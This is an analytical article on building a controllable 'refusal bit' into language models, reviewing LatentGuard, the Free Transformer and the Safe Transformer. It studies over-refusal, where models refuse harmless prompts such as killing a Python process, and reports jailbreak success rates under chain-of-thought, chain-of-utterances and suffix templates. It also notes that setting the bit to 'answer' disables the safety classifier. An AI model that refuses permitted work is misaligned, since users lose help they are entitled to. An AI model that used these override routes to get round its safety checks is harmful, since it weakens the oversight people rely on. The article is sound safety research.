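| Prompts | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, fine-tuned | Qwen3, latent set | Mistral, original | Mistral, fine-tuned | Mistral, latent set |
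|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 0.0 | 41.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench | 3.9 | 98.4 | 100 | 3.1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Adaptive | 2.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 100 |
| PAP | 0.7 | 79.0 | 92.2 | 0.7 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| DRA | 0.0 | 91.4 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 85.9 | 99.2 |

The first row is the most relevant to overriding refusal. Fine-tuning had made Qwen3 refuse 41.4% of harmless prompts, and setting the latent to "benign" removed all these refusals without retraining. Unlike SafeSwitch, this intervention overrode refusals stored in the model's weights.

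However, the refusals may have been unusually easy to remove. The harmless prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which the original models almost never refused. In one example, the fine-tuned model was given the request "Describe the structure of an atom", generated a further request about surgery without anaesthetic, and refused that. The intervention therefore corrected a fault that the first stage had introduced. A refusal of the Python question may be harder to override, because the alarming word is in the prompt itself.

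The results also seem to assume that someone has chosen the right setting for each kind of prompt. They are good evidence for manual mode, but they don't show how often the system would choose correctly by reading its own latent. The gains against attacks are less certain than the results in the first row. Fine-tuning produced most of these gains, and Shu and colleagues say only that refusal rates varied between runs with a standard deviation below 10%. They also tried many layers and intervention strengths, and the figures for Qwen3 under attack match the results from the best settings they found.

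Another of their examples shows why an operator shouldn't treat the model's explanation as independent evidence about the prompt. The prompt, which they class as adversarial, asks how elderly people come to fall on stairs and frames this as a question about prevention. Before the intervention, the model's explanation described the question as legitimate, and the model answered it. With the latent set to "attack", the explanation changed to fit the setting and described the same question as a "thinly veiled attempt" to obtain harmful information.

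The labels came from a commercial firewall product, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the product's errors could carry over into the latent. Unlike CB-LLM, LatentGuard has no training step that keeps safety information out of the unlabelled numbers. Shu and colleagues did not release the code or models, because the same controls could help people get around safety training or suppress legitimate content.

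### The Free Transformer

LatentGuard adds its VAE to a finished model. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, October 2025) instead trains language models from scratch with a latent code in the middle of the network. Its aim is better text modelling in general, and it doesn't deal with refusal.

Fleuret's motivating example is a model that writes film reviews, some positive and some negative. An ordinary model never chooses between the two. It writes a few words, estimates from them which kind of review it is writing, and continues in the same way. A simplified version makes the cost clear. Suppose a hidden coin flip $Z$ is 0 or 1, and each token copies $Z$ but is wrong 10% of the time. A model that knows $Z = 1$ gives the next token a 90% chance of being 1. A model that has seen only a single token, a 1, has to allow for the possibility that this token was wrong:

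$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

Inferring a review's type from the tokens already written becomes more complicated as the text grows, and a few misleading tokens can send the model in the wrong direction. The shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues found is a similar weakness. In slides about the Free Transformer, Fleuret notes that a developer could start each review with a token that indicates its type, as Jain and colleagues did for refusals. The Free Transformer instead learns its own variables, without labels.

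During training, it processes a text in four steps:

1. The first half of the layers processes the text as usual.
2. An encoder, made of one extra layer and a small readout, looks at the whole text, including words that the model has yet to predict. For each token position, it produces the probabilities of 16 bits.
3. The system draws the bits at random from these probabilities. Sixteen bits can form $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ different codes, and each code has its own learned vector.
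4. The next layer receives that vector added to part of its input, and the second half of the network predicts the tokens.

Each bit is drawn as either 0 or 1, so ordinary training can't adjust it smoothly. The model therefore uses the drawn code to process the text, but training calculates the weight updates as if the model had used the probabilities.

The encoder needs existing text, so it supplies codes only for the tokens of the prompt. When the model generates a reply, the system draws each new code at random from a uniform prior over all 65,536 codes. The second half of the network has learned to turn any code into coherent text, so a random code amounts to a random choice about what to write.

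### Limiting the code

If the encoder could pass on unlimited information, it could copy the upcoming words into the code. The model would then do very well in training and fail in use, when the codes are random. Fleuret therefore added a penalty for each position $t$:

$$\max\left(0,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(Q(Z_t \mid S)\,\|\,P(Z_t)\right) - \kappa\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the text $S$, $P$ is the uniform prior, and $\kappa$ is an allowance. The divergence is zero if the encoder chooses codes at random and 16 bits if it always picks one particular code. With an allowance of half a bit, the encoder could, for example, leave 15 bits completely random and set the last one as intended 89% of the time.

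In a small experiment on the effect of the allowance, Fleuret trained a model on lines of underscores, each with a block of eight identical letters at a random position and scattered exclamation marks as noise. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per token, the model did not use the code. At 1/8 of a bit, the code held the position of the block. At 1 bit, it held the position and the noise. At 8 bits, it held the entire line, and the generated lines were wrong.

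The full-size models also failed at 4 bits per token. A single refusal bit for a whole reply carries far less information, so it's unlikely to cause the same collapse.

### Gains and overhead

The largest test compared two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. The Free Transformer had an allowance of half a bit. The table gives selected scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Standard model | Free Transformer |
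|---|---:|---:|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8 | 29.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.1 | 71.1 |

The extra layer added about 3.1% to compute and memory for this model, and 3.6% for a smaller one with 1.5 billion parameters. Fleuret kept training settings tuned for the standard models, which if anything put the Free Transformer at a disadvantage.

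Individual scores are noisy, though. In shorter runs with 200 billion tokens, the CommonsenseQA score was 35.6% for the standard model, 29.2% with an allowance of a quarter of a bit and 45.0% with half a bit. Averaged over the last third of the long run, the Free Transformer still scored higher on all five benchmarks where it finished ahead. The evidence for better reasoning is promising, but there is stronger evidence that a discrete code in the middle of the network doesn't noticeably damage a model that trains with it from the start. Fleuret didn't test other depths, and adding a code to a finished chat model could have different effects.

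### What a refusal bit can take from each design

CB-LLM provides the named variable and evidence that a developer has to train the rest of the network to respond to it. LatentGuard provides a way to supervise such a variable, using safety labels to give chosen parts of a latent a fixed meaning. Its latent is continuous, whereas a bit has only two settings, so the operator has to choose how strongly to push each number, and the best strength varies with the layer.

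The Free Transformer has a place for a refusal bit halfway through the network, where the layers below can compute its value and the layers above can act on it. Its own codes are unlabeled and chosen at random for each new token, so they can't serve as a refusal decision as they stand. A developer would have to compute the bit from the prompt and train it on labels, as Feng and colleagues did when they adapted this design for the Safe Transformer.

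## The Safe Transformer's design and training, March 2026

In March 2026 Feng and colleagues inserted a code like the Free Transformer's between the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small, finished chat model from Meta with about a billion weights. The model had already learned to refuse some requests. They fixed the meaning of one bit of the code, the safety bit $s$, so that 1 means answer and 0 means refuse. The other bits, $u$, have no labels. Training added new parts and slightly adjusted the upper layers, and it needed only one graphics processor.

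### From prompt to reply

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?" In automatic mode, the model handles the question as follows:

1. Llama's lower layers process the prompt as usual and produce a hidden state $h_t$ for each token.
2. A new layer, the bidirectional encoder, mixes information across these hidden states. Unlike Llama's own layers, it lets a token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.
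3. A small "write-in" network turns the encoder's output into raw scores, called logits. The logit $z_0$ is for the safety bit, and the others are for the bits of $u$.
4. The system sets $s = 1$ if $z_0 > 0$ and $s = 0$ otherwise. A harmless question like this one should get $s = 1$.
5. The system gives every position in the prompt and the reply the same $s$, along with its own random setting of $u$.
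6. A small "read-out" network turns each position's $s$ and $u$ into a vector $r_t$.
7. A cross-attention layer brings the hidden states and these vectors together. Attention compares a token's query with a set of keys to decide how much of each corresponding value to take in. Here the queries come from the hidden states, and the keys and values come from the vectors $r_t$.
8. The upper layers process the result and predict the next token. The model then repeats the process for each new token, with $s$ unchanged.

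Before step 6, the system converts the bits of $u$ into a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1. With three bits there are eight combinations, numbered 0 to 7. The setting (1, 0, 1) has the number

$$1 \times 4 + 0 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$$

so its one-hot code is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). With $s = 1$ in front, the read-out network receives nine numbers. The one-hot form lets the network learn a separate vector for each combination, so (1, 0, 1) doesn't have to resemble (1, 0, 0).

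In step 5, the Safe Transformer uses random codes for both the prompt and the reply, whereas the Free Transformer uses an encoder to compute the prompt's codes and random codes only for the reply. The Safe Transformer draws all its codes before the reply starts, so that each position keeps the same code as the reply grows.

Fleuret notes that inserting a code too early in the model gives the encoder less to work with, while inserting it too late leaves fewer layers to act on it. For safety, there is some reason to insert it late. Han and colleagues found that harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered were mixed together in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and became more distinct in later ones.

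### One bit from many logits

The write-in network produces a safety logit at every token of the prompt, but the model needs a single bit. Feng and colleagues describe two ways to get one. The "eos" method uses the logit at the end-of-sentence token, and the "average" method uses the mean over all $T$ tokens:

$$\text{eos: } s = 1 \text{ if } z_{T,0} > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{average: } s = 1 \text{ if } \bar{z}_0 > 0$$

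Here $\bar{z}_0$ is the mean, and $s$ is 0 when the condition fails. With made-up logits of 3, 2, 1 and −2, the eos method gives a refusal because the last logit is negative, while the average method gives an answer because the mean is 1.

Feng and colleagues justify the eos method by noting that the encoder lets the last position attend to the whole prompt, but an ordinary layer would allow this too. Bidirectional attention matters more for the average method, because without it the logits of early tokens couldn't reflect later words.

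Averaging can also hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If 950 tokens had a logit of 10 and 50 had a logit of −20, the mean would still be 8.5. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that detectors trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One of their remedies was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. The Safe Transformer's encoder may have less of this problem, because every token can attend to the harmful passage, which can change that token's logit.

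### Training through a threshold

Rounding a logit to a bit blocks the gradients that training relies on. A gradient measures how much the loss changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. If $z_0$ moves from 0.30 to 0.29, $s$ is still 1 and the loss is the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and training can't use it to adjust the weights that produced $z_0$.

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The model uses the hard bit to compute its output, but the gradient calculation treats the threshold as if it passed its input through unchanged:

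$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_0} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}$$

Suppose $z_0$ is 0.3 and the gradient with respect to $s$ is 0.5, so a smaller $s$ would reduce the loss. If training could adjust $z_0$ directly with a step size of 0.1, each step would lower it by 0.05. After six steps $z_0$ would reach 0 and the bit would flip.

The estimate is biased. Bengio and colleagues note that it has the right sign for a single layer of such units but not necessarily for several. It still gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, of the methods they compared on a small digit-recognition task.

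Feng and colleagues describe two stages of training for the Safe Transformer, and neither seems to depend on this estimate. The Stage 1 losses can be computed from the unrounded logits, and the encoder stays frozen in Stage 2, so no gradient has to pass through the threshold. A developer who wanted to train the encoder and the upper layers together would need the estimate.

### Stage 1: learning to classify prompts

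Stage 1 trains the encoder and the write-in network while Llama's own weights stay frozen. It uses 36,000 prompts without replies. The 18,000 safe prompts are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. The 18,000 unsafe prompts come from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and each had drawn at least one unsafe reply.

The loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the cross-entropy loss that Li and Kim used, applied to the safety bit, with $\sigma(z_0)$ as the probability that the prompt is safe.

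A logit of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the prompt is safe. The loss is then 0.13 if the prompt is safe and 2.13 if it isn't.

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the bits of $u$ are from fair coin flips. For a bit that is 1 with probability $p$, it equals

$$p \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$ nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The quantity is zero for a fair coin flip and $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, for a bit that always has the same value.

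After ten passes through the data, the encoder separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on a held-out test set. With the eos method, the average logit was 17.0 for safe prompts and −14.3 for unsafe ones. Read as a probability, a logit of 17 implies a chance of about one in 24 million that the prompt is unsafe, and 36,000 training prompts are too few to support that estimate. When two classes are easy to separate, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits grow, so long training tends to inflate them. An operator could log $z_0$ as well as $s$, but it doesn't give a calibrated probability.

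### What the encoder may have learned

The near-perfect separation is weak evidence that the encoder recognises harm, because all the safe prompts came from one source and all the unsafe prompts from another. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, points out that when every dataset is entirely safe or entirely harmful, anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. An encoder that had learned to recognise the style of Alpaca's instructions would do very well on this test.

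Fomin measured the size of this problem with simple classifiers trained on the hidden states of four language models, using 18 datasets of harmless prompts and various kinds of attack. Fomin compared the usual test, in which the training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with one that leaves an entire dataset out of training and tests on it. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

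For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on datasets that the classifier had not seen. Across the four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. The gap also appeared on datasets that mixed safe and malicious prompts, so single-label datasets aren't the only cause. Standard corrections, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

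In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran experiments that resemble Stage 1 more closely. They trained classifiers on hidden states, using harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTails, a safety dataset by some of the researchers behind PKU-SafeRLHF. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.5% on new prompts from the same two datasets. It fell to 86.0% on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, and to 29.0% on the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% on those in AdvBench.

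Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by rewriting harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama classifier trained on Alpaca and AdvBench recognised only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, it recognised 96.0%. It had apparently learned to treat commands in a certain style as harmful. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

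These classifiers were simpler than the Safe Transformer's encoder, which has an attention layer. But a more powerful classifier can learn the same shortcuts, and the Stage 1 data has no examples to counter them, such as the borderline harmless requests in Jain and colleagues' training data. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the Python question did get a refusal. The labels may also add errors, because a prompt that once drew an unsafe reply isn't necessarily a harmful request.

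### Stage 2: two replies to every prompt

Stage 2 trains the rest of the model to follow the bit. Feng and colleagues made 18,000 examples by using each of 9,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca-GPT4 twice, once with $s = 1$ and a helpful answer, and once with $s = 0$ and a refusal chosen at random from 12 fixed sentences. For instance, a question about the benefits of data visualization tools appears once with a description of those benefits and once with "This is something I cannot assist with."

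This stage trains the read-out network and adjusts the upper layers using LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, which limits the size of $A$ and $B$. Feng and colleagues used $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$. For a $d \times d$ matrix, LoRA then learns $16d$ numbers instead of $d^2$. They applied LoRA only to the attention matrices.

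Feng and colleagues call this contrastive training, although the contrast is entirely in the data. Stage 2 uses ordinary cross-entropy on the tokens of each reply, and no single term of the loss includes both copies of a prompt. A contrastive loss usually compares examples directly, for instance by pulling the hidden states of similar examples together and pushing those of different examples apart.

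### The cost of ignoring the bit

The pairs give the model a strong reason to use $s$, because the prompt gives no clue about which reply comes next. To see how strong, split the probability of a reply $y$ into the probability of its type $k$ (answer or refusal) and the probability of its exact wording:

$$p(y \mid x, s) = p(k \mid x, s)\; p(y \mid x, s, k)$$

The loss is $-\ln p(y \mid x, s)$, so it splits into a cost for the type and a cost for the wording. A model that ignores $s$ has to give a refusal the same probability $q$ for both copies of a prompt. Half the copies call for a refusal and half for an answer, so the average cost for the type is at least

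$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q) \;\geq\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$. A model that predicts an answer with high probability, at $q = 0.1$, would have a loss of 1.20 nats. A model that follows $s$ can reduce this loss almost to zero. The loss on the wording doesn't change the comparison, because $s$ adds no information about the wording once the type is known. Ignoring the bit therefore adds at least $\ln 2$ nats to the average loss per reply, however well the model interprets the prompt.

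The even split between answers and refusals makes this minimum as large as possible. With nine answers for every refusal, a model could ignore $s$ and increase its loss by only 0.33 nats.

Li and Kim's training data allowed their model to rely on the prompt alone. Feng and colleagues' pairs prevent this, and are probably the most useful idea in the design for anyone who wants an override.

### What the pairs don't train

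The derivation shows that the model has to use $s$ somewhere in the reply, but most of the training loss from ignoring $s$ comes from the first few tokens. Once a reply begins "I cannot help", the model can tell from the text that it is a refusal and complete it without $s$. Training therefore does little to make the model use the bit later in the reply. No training example begins as an answer and then turns into a refusal because $s = 0$. This resembles the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues described, so prefilling attacks would be a natural test of whether the bit still has an effect after a harmful opening.

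Stage 2 also contains no harmful prompts, so nobody has to write harmful answers and the model isn't trained to give them. The model has to generalise from refusing harmless requests to refusing harmful ones, which should be easy because the same 12 sentences fit any prompt.

Overriding a refusal is harder to learn from this data. The original Llama would presumably have answered nearly all of the 9,000 prompts anyway, so training with $s = 1$ mostly preserves its existing behavior. Few if any examples train the model to answer a prompt it would originally have refused. Feng and colleagues say that the original model's refusals of dangerous requests remain when $s = 1$. Its mistaken refusals could remain too.

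The bit $s$ also has a slightly different meaning in each stage. In Stage 1 it records whether a prompt looks safe, while in Stage 2 it determines whether the model answers, and Feng and colleagues set it by hand regardless of the prompt's content. An operator can change the model's behaviour by changing $s$ without changing the encoder's classification, so the log can keep $z_0$ as a record of that original classification.

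### Do the unlabelled bits carry meaning?

Feng and colleagues first say that the bits in $u$ "encode semantic content for generation" and let meaning pass through the bottleneck. After testing the bits, they conclude that $u$ encodes "stylistic and lexical variation rather than factual content".

In the test, they set $s = 1$ and generated replies to the same prompts with ten different random draws of $u$. The model always chose the most likely next token, so any differences between replies came from $u$. Three of the prompts gave these results:

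| Request | Different replies in ten draws |
|---|---:|
| Three health tips | 9 |
| A short account of photosynthesis | 6 |
| France's capital | 1 |

With random values of $u$, the replies stayed on topic, and all ten replies about France were identical. This rules out the first account. If $u$ carried the user's question to the upper layers, random values would have produced replies to random questions.

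The training also does nothing to make $u$ informative. In the Free Transformer, an informative code improves the prediction of the text, and Fleuret allows each code a certain amount of information before the KL penalty applies. Feng and colleagues' Stage 1 has neither the prediction loss nor the allowance. Its only term that involves $u$ is the KL term, which is lowest when every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every prompt. Stage 2 doesn't train the encoder, so it can't change this.

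The second account may also be overstated, because any small random disturbance to the hidden states could produce the same pattern. A request for health tips has many good openings with similar probabilities, so a slight disturbance can change which is most probable. It is less likely to change the reply to the question about France, which has one obvious answer. To show that $u$ encodes style, researchers would have to use the same codes with many prompts and find that each code had a similar effect across them. Fleuret made a comparable check on artificial data by generating several lines from one shared code. At a suitable allowance, the block of letters appeared in nearly the same place in each line.

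### The path around the bottleneck

If $u$ is random, the vectors $r_t$ can carry at most one bit about the prompt to the upper layers, namely $s$. That isn't enough to answer questions. Questions about the capitals of France and Japan are both harmless, so both should get $s = 1$, and a model that received only the codes could not distinguish them. The content of the prompt must therefore reach the upper layers through the hidden states.

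Feng and colleagues' published algorithm shows one way in, because the hidden states supply the queries for the cross-attention layer. The output of that layer at token $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_j a_{tj} W_V r_j$$

where $W_V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{tj}$ depend on the hidden state $h_t$ and add up to 1. The hidden state decides how much of each vector to take, but the vectors themselves contain only $s$ and random codes. It's hard to see how a mixture of random codes could reliably convey "France" when the codes change with every draw.

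A more likely route is a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

$$h'_t = h_t + o_t$$

Transformer layers normally have a residual connection. The algorithm doesn't show one, but Fleuret left residual connections out of the diagram of the parent design "for clarity", and Feng and colleagues may have done the same. This is an inference, but a residual connection would also explain why the model behaves much like the original Llama when $s = 1$.

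If $u$ has little effect, all the vectors $r_j$ are nearly the same for a given $s$, so their weighted average is nearly the same whatever the weights are. The cross-attention layer would then in effect add one of two fixed vectors to every hidden state, one for "answer" and one for "refuse". Bosco and Srinivasan's gate also adds a fixed vector to produce refusals, but they calculated theirs for a finished model, whereas Feng and colleagues trained the upper layers to respond to both settings.

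It also makes "information bottleneck" a misleading name for the module as a whole. The term has a precise meaning, which Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, express as the objective

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Z$ is the compressed code, $Y$ is the output to predict, and $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. A larger $\beta$ forces more compression. The network that predicts $Y$ receives only $Z$, so it can't use any information about the input that $Z$ leaves out. When Alemi and colleagues trained such a network to recognise handwritten digits, its errors rose sharply once the code held less than about 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits.

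In the Safe Transformer, the encoder's classification passes through a single bit, but the prompt's content also reaches the upper layers by another route, the second path $\psi(x)$ that Koh and colleagues warned about. The hidden states may still encode that a request is dangerous, and the upper layers may still use this to produce a refusal when $s = 1$. Stage 2 can discourage such refusals only on the harmless prompts it contains.

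The second path also makes some of Feng and colleagues' explanations less convincing. They suggest that the bottleneck stops attackers from using chains of reasoning to manipulate the model, and that it may remove reasoning steps needed for arithmetic. But if the hidden states bypass the bottleneck, the attacker's text and the arithmetic both still reach the upper layers. The model could resist attacks simply because the encoder sets $s = 0$, and it could have lost arithmetic ability because the fine-tuning data contained no mathematics, which Feng and colleagues also mention as a cause.

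### How much does the encoder differ from a probe?

Feng and colleagues object that someone can bypass or remove SafeSwitch's probe, and they present combining the classifier and the switch in one component as an answer. They also argue that developers know what the safety bit does because they built it that way, whereas other methods require searching a finished model for a direction that controls refusal.

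The second argument is stronger. Stage 2 gives the upper layers a definite input to follow and trains them on both of its settings. Han and colleagues trained SafeSwitch's refusal head only to refuse, so their switch has no trained "answer" setting.

The first argument is weaker because the Safe Transformer's classifier is a kind of probe. Stage 1 trains a small network to predict safety labels from a frozen model's hidden states, much as Han and colleagues did. The problems that Fomin, and Wang and colleagues, found in such classifiers come from the training data, and moving the classifier inside the model doesn't solve them. Anyone who controls the model can also easily disable the classifier by setting $s = 1$ for every prompt, which has much the same effect as removing a separate detector.

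Kramár and colleagues worked on external probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind deployed in its Gemini models. Their probes need little extra compute because the language model has already computed the hidden states. In one version, a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. This combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Like other detectors, though, the probes did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and the new techniques did little against attackers who adapted to them.

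The Safe Transformer could use the same arrangement. When $z_0$ is close to zero, the system could use a larger model to make the decision and write the result into $s$. A developer could also replace the encoder with an external filter or a company's own rules for setting the bit. The upper layers would not need to change, because at generation time they receive only $s$ from the encoder.

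## What the Safe Transformer's tests show, March 2026

Feng and colleagues tested the Safe Transformer on XSTest, three sets of harmful questions, and four tests of general ability. They ran XSTest in automatic mode, where the encoder sets the bit, and twice in manual mode, with the bit held at 1 and then at 0. The table shows their percentages as counts out of XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

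| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused | Handled correctly (of 450) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 237 (94.8%) | 84 (42.0%) | 321 |
| Bit held at 1 (answer) | 238 (95.2%) | 78 (39.0%) | 316 |
| Bit held at 0 (refuse) | 0 (0%) | 200 (100%) | 200 |
| Automatic mode | 82 (32.8%) | 199 (99.5%) | 281 |

A fine-tuned Llama without the bit handled 322 prompts correctly, one more than the original.

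### Setting the bit by hand

With the bit at 0, the model refused all 450 prompts. With the bit at 1, it refused 90 of them, 12 safe and 78 unsafe. The prompts were the same in both runs, so this is the kind of intervention that Joshi and colleagues ask for:

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid do(s=0)) = 1 \qquad\qquad p(\text{refuse} \mid do(s=1)) = \frac{90}{450} = 0.20$$

This shows that the bit has a large causal effect. It is better evidence of control than the match between tokens and replies in Jain and colleagues' test, where the model mostly chose the tokens itself.

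But the bit isn't the whole decision. Let $b(x)$ be 1 if the training that Llama already had would lead it to refuse prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The results fit a simple rule:

$$\text{refuse if } s = 0 \text{ or } b(x) = 1$$

The model always refuses when $s = 0$, but when $s = 1$ the old weights determine whether it refuses, and no variable records the decision. Someone who finds $s = 1$ in a log can be fairly sure that a harmless request got an answer, but the model still refused 39% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

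Feng and colleagues take the close match between the $s = 1$ row and the original model as a sign that their training preserved Llama's safety behaviour. That seems right, and many operators would welcome the 78 refusals of unsafe prompts. But the match also means that the override barely reduced Llama's own mistakes. The original model failed to answer 13 safe prompts, and the model with the bit at 1 failed to answer 12.

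*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows one such mistake. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same chat model, refused when asked how to "smash" an exam next week. If it also refused in Feng and colleagues' test, holding the bit at 1 probably didn't help.

The test of the override was also easy because this Llama rarely refuses safe prompts to begin with, so the 95.2% mostly reflects the starting model. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6% of safe prompts, and adding a safety bit to that model in the same way would presumably leave most of those refusals in place.

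### Automatic mode refuses two safe prompts in three

In automatic mode, the model refused every unsafe prompt but one. It also refused 168 of the 250 safe prompts, including the Python question.

Compared with the original Llama, automatic mode refused 115 more unsafe prompts and 155 more safe ones. On this mix of prompts, an operator should prefer it only if failing to refuse an unsafe prompt is at least 1.35 times as bad as refusing a safe one. Many operators would accept that. But XSTest is 44% unsafe, and real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests. In a made-up batch of 1,000 alarming-sounding requests, 100 of them harmful, the rates above would give:

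| | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original Llama | 58 | 47 |
| Automatic mode | 0 or 1 | 605 |

Setting the bit to 1 can reverse most of the wrongful refusals, but someone has to notice them first. If the 82 safe prompts that the model answered in automatic mode also get answers with the bit at 1, the override turns 156 of the 168 refusals into answers.

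The counts also help separate refusals caused by the encoder from those caused by the old weights. With the bit at 1, 12 safe prompts drew refusals, so the encoder must have flagged at least 156 of the 250, or 62.4%. For unsafe prompts, the old weights could account for up to 78 of the 199 refusals, so the encoder may have flagged as few as 121, and its detection rate could be anywhere from 60.5% to 99.5%. These bounds are approximate because the random codes $u$ may have changed a few replies between runs. The 99.5% refusal rate on unsafe prompts measures the combined effect of both safeguards, not the accuracy of the bit.

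### Did the encoder learn the difference between two datasets?

The same encoder had separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out examples from its training sources. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to a conservative bias, meaning that the encoder tends to classify prompts near the boundary as harmful. However, Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts to be clearly safe and to resemble unsafe ones only in vocabulary, as in a question about killing a Python process, which is unambiguous to a person who reads the whole sentence.

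The other explanation is that the encoder learned to tell Alpaca's instructions from PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts. Wang and colleagues found that such a task can be done without a language model. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on pairs of one harmless and one harmful dataset. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs. A classifier on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has done hardly any processing, reached 97.9%.

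The language model itself may still be able to recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 whether prompts were safe, it correctly classified 99.8% of AdvBench, 99.5% of HarmBench, and every harmless prompt from Alpaca and Dolly. Their trained classifiers had failed badly on unfamiliar datasets, including these. The prompts were easy cases, so this doesn't show that a model with a billion weights would get the Python question right if asked. But it is a reason to compare the encoder with asking the model directly whether a prompt is safe.

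It's less clear which shortcut the encoder took. It may have learned to associate questions with harm, since every XSTest prompt is a question and Alpaca consists largely of instructions. The attack results below suggest that this isn't the full explanation. AdversarialQA's example prompts are commands, and when Feng and colleagues gave that set's requests to the models plainly, the Safe Transformer answered harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the original Llama. A response to alarming words would explain both results better, and Feng and colleagues attribute the refusal of the Python question to the word "kill". Testing the encoder on ordinary questions from a third dataset, with no alarming words, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

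Better training data might reduce false alarms a good deal. Han and colleagues trained SafeSwitch's probes on data that included harmless prompts with the same sentence structure as the harmful ones. Those probes raised false alarms on 21.4% of over-refusal prompts, compared with at least 62.4% for the Safe Transformer. The models differ, and the prompts may too, so only the direction of the gap is informative.

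### Harmful questions and attacks

The harmful questions came from AdversarialQA (500 questions), DangerousQA (200) and CatQA (550). Feng and colleagues asked each one plainly and with three jailbreak templates. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the two ways of computing the bit from the encoder's logits in separate columns.

| Template | Questions | Original | Fine-tuned | Safe Transformer (eos) | Safe Transformer (average) |
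|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | AdversarialQA | 33.20 | 6.40 | 2.80 | 3.40 |
| | DangerousQA | 13.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | CatQA | 34.91 | 18.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chain of thought | AdversarialQA | 35.60 | 21.40 | 2.40 | 3.80 |
| | DangerousQA | 33.50 | 19.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | CatQA | 50.18 | 30.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chain of utterances | AdversarialQA | 10.80 | 6.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | DangerousQA | 16.50 | 28.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
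| | CatQA | 11.09 | 36.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Suffix | AdversarialQA | 29.60 | 5.80 | 20.40 | 18.60 |
| | DangerousQA | 5.00 | 3.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | CatQA | 16.18 | 16.18 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Average of the three sets | | 24.13 | 16.59 | 2.19 | 2.15 |

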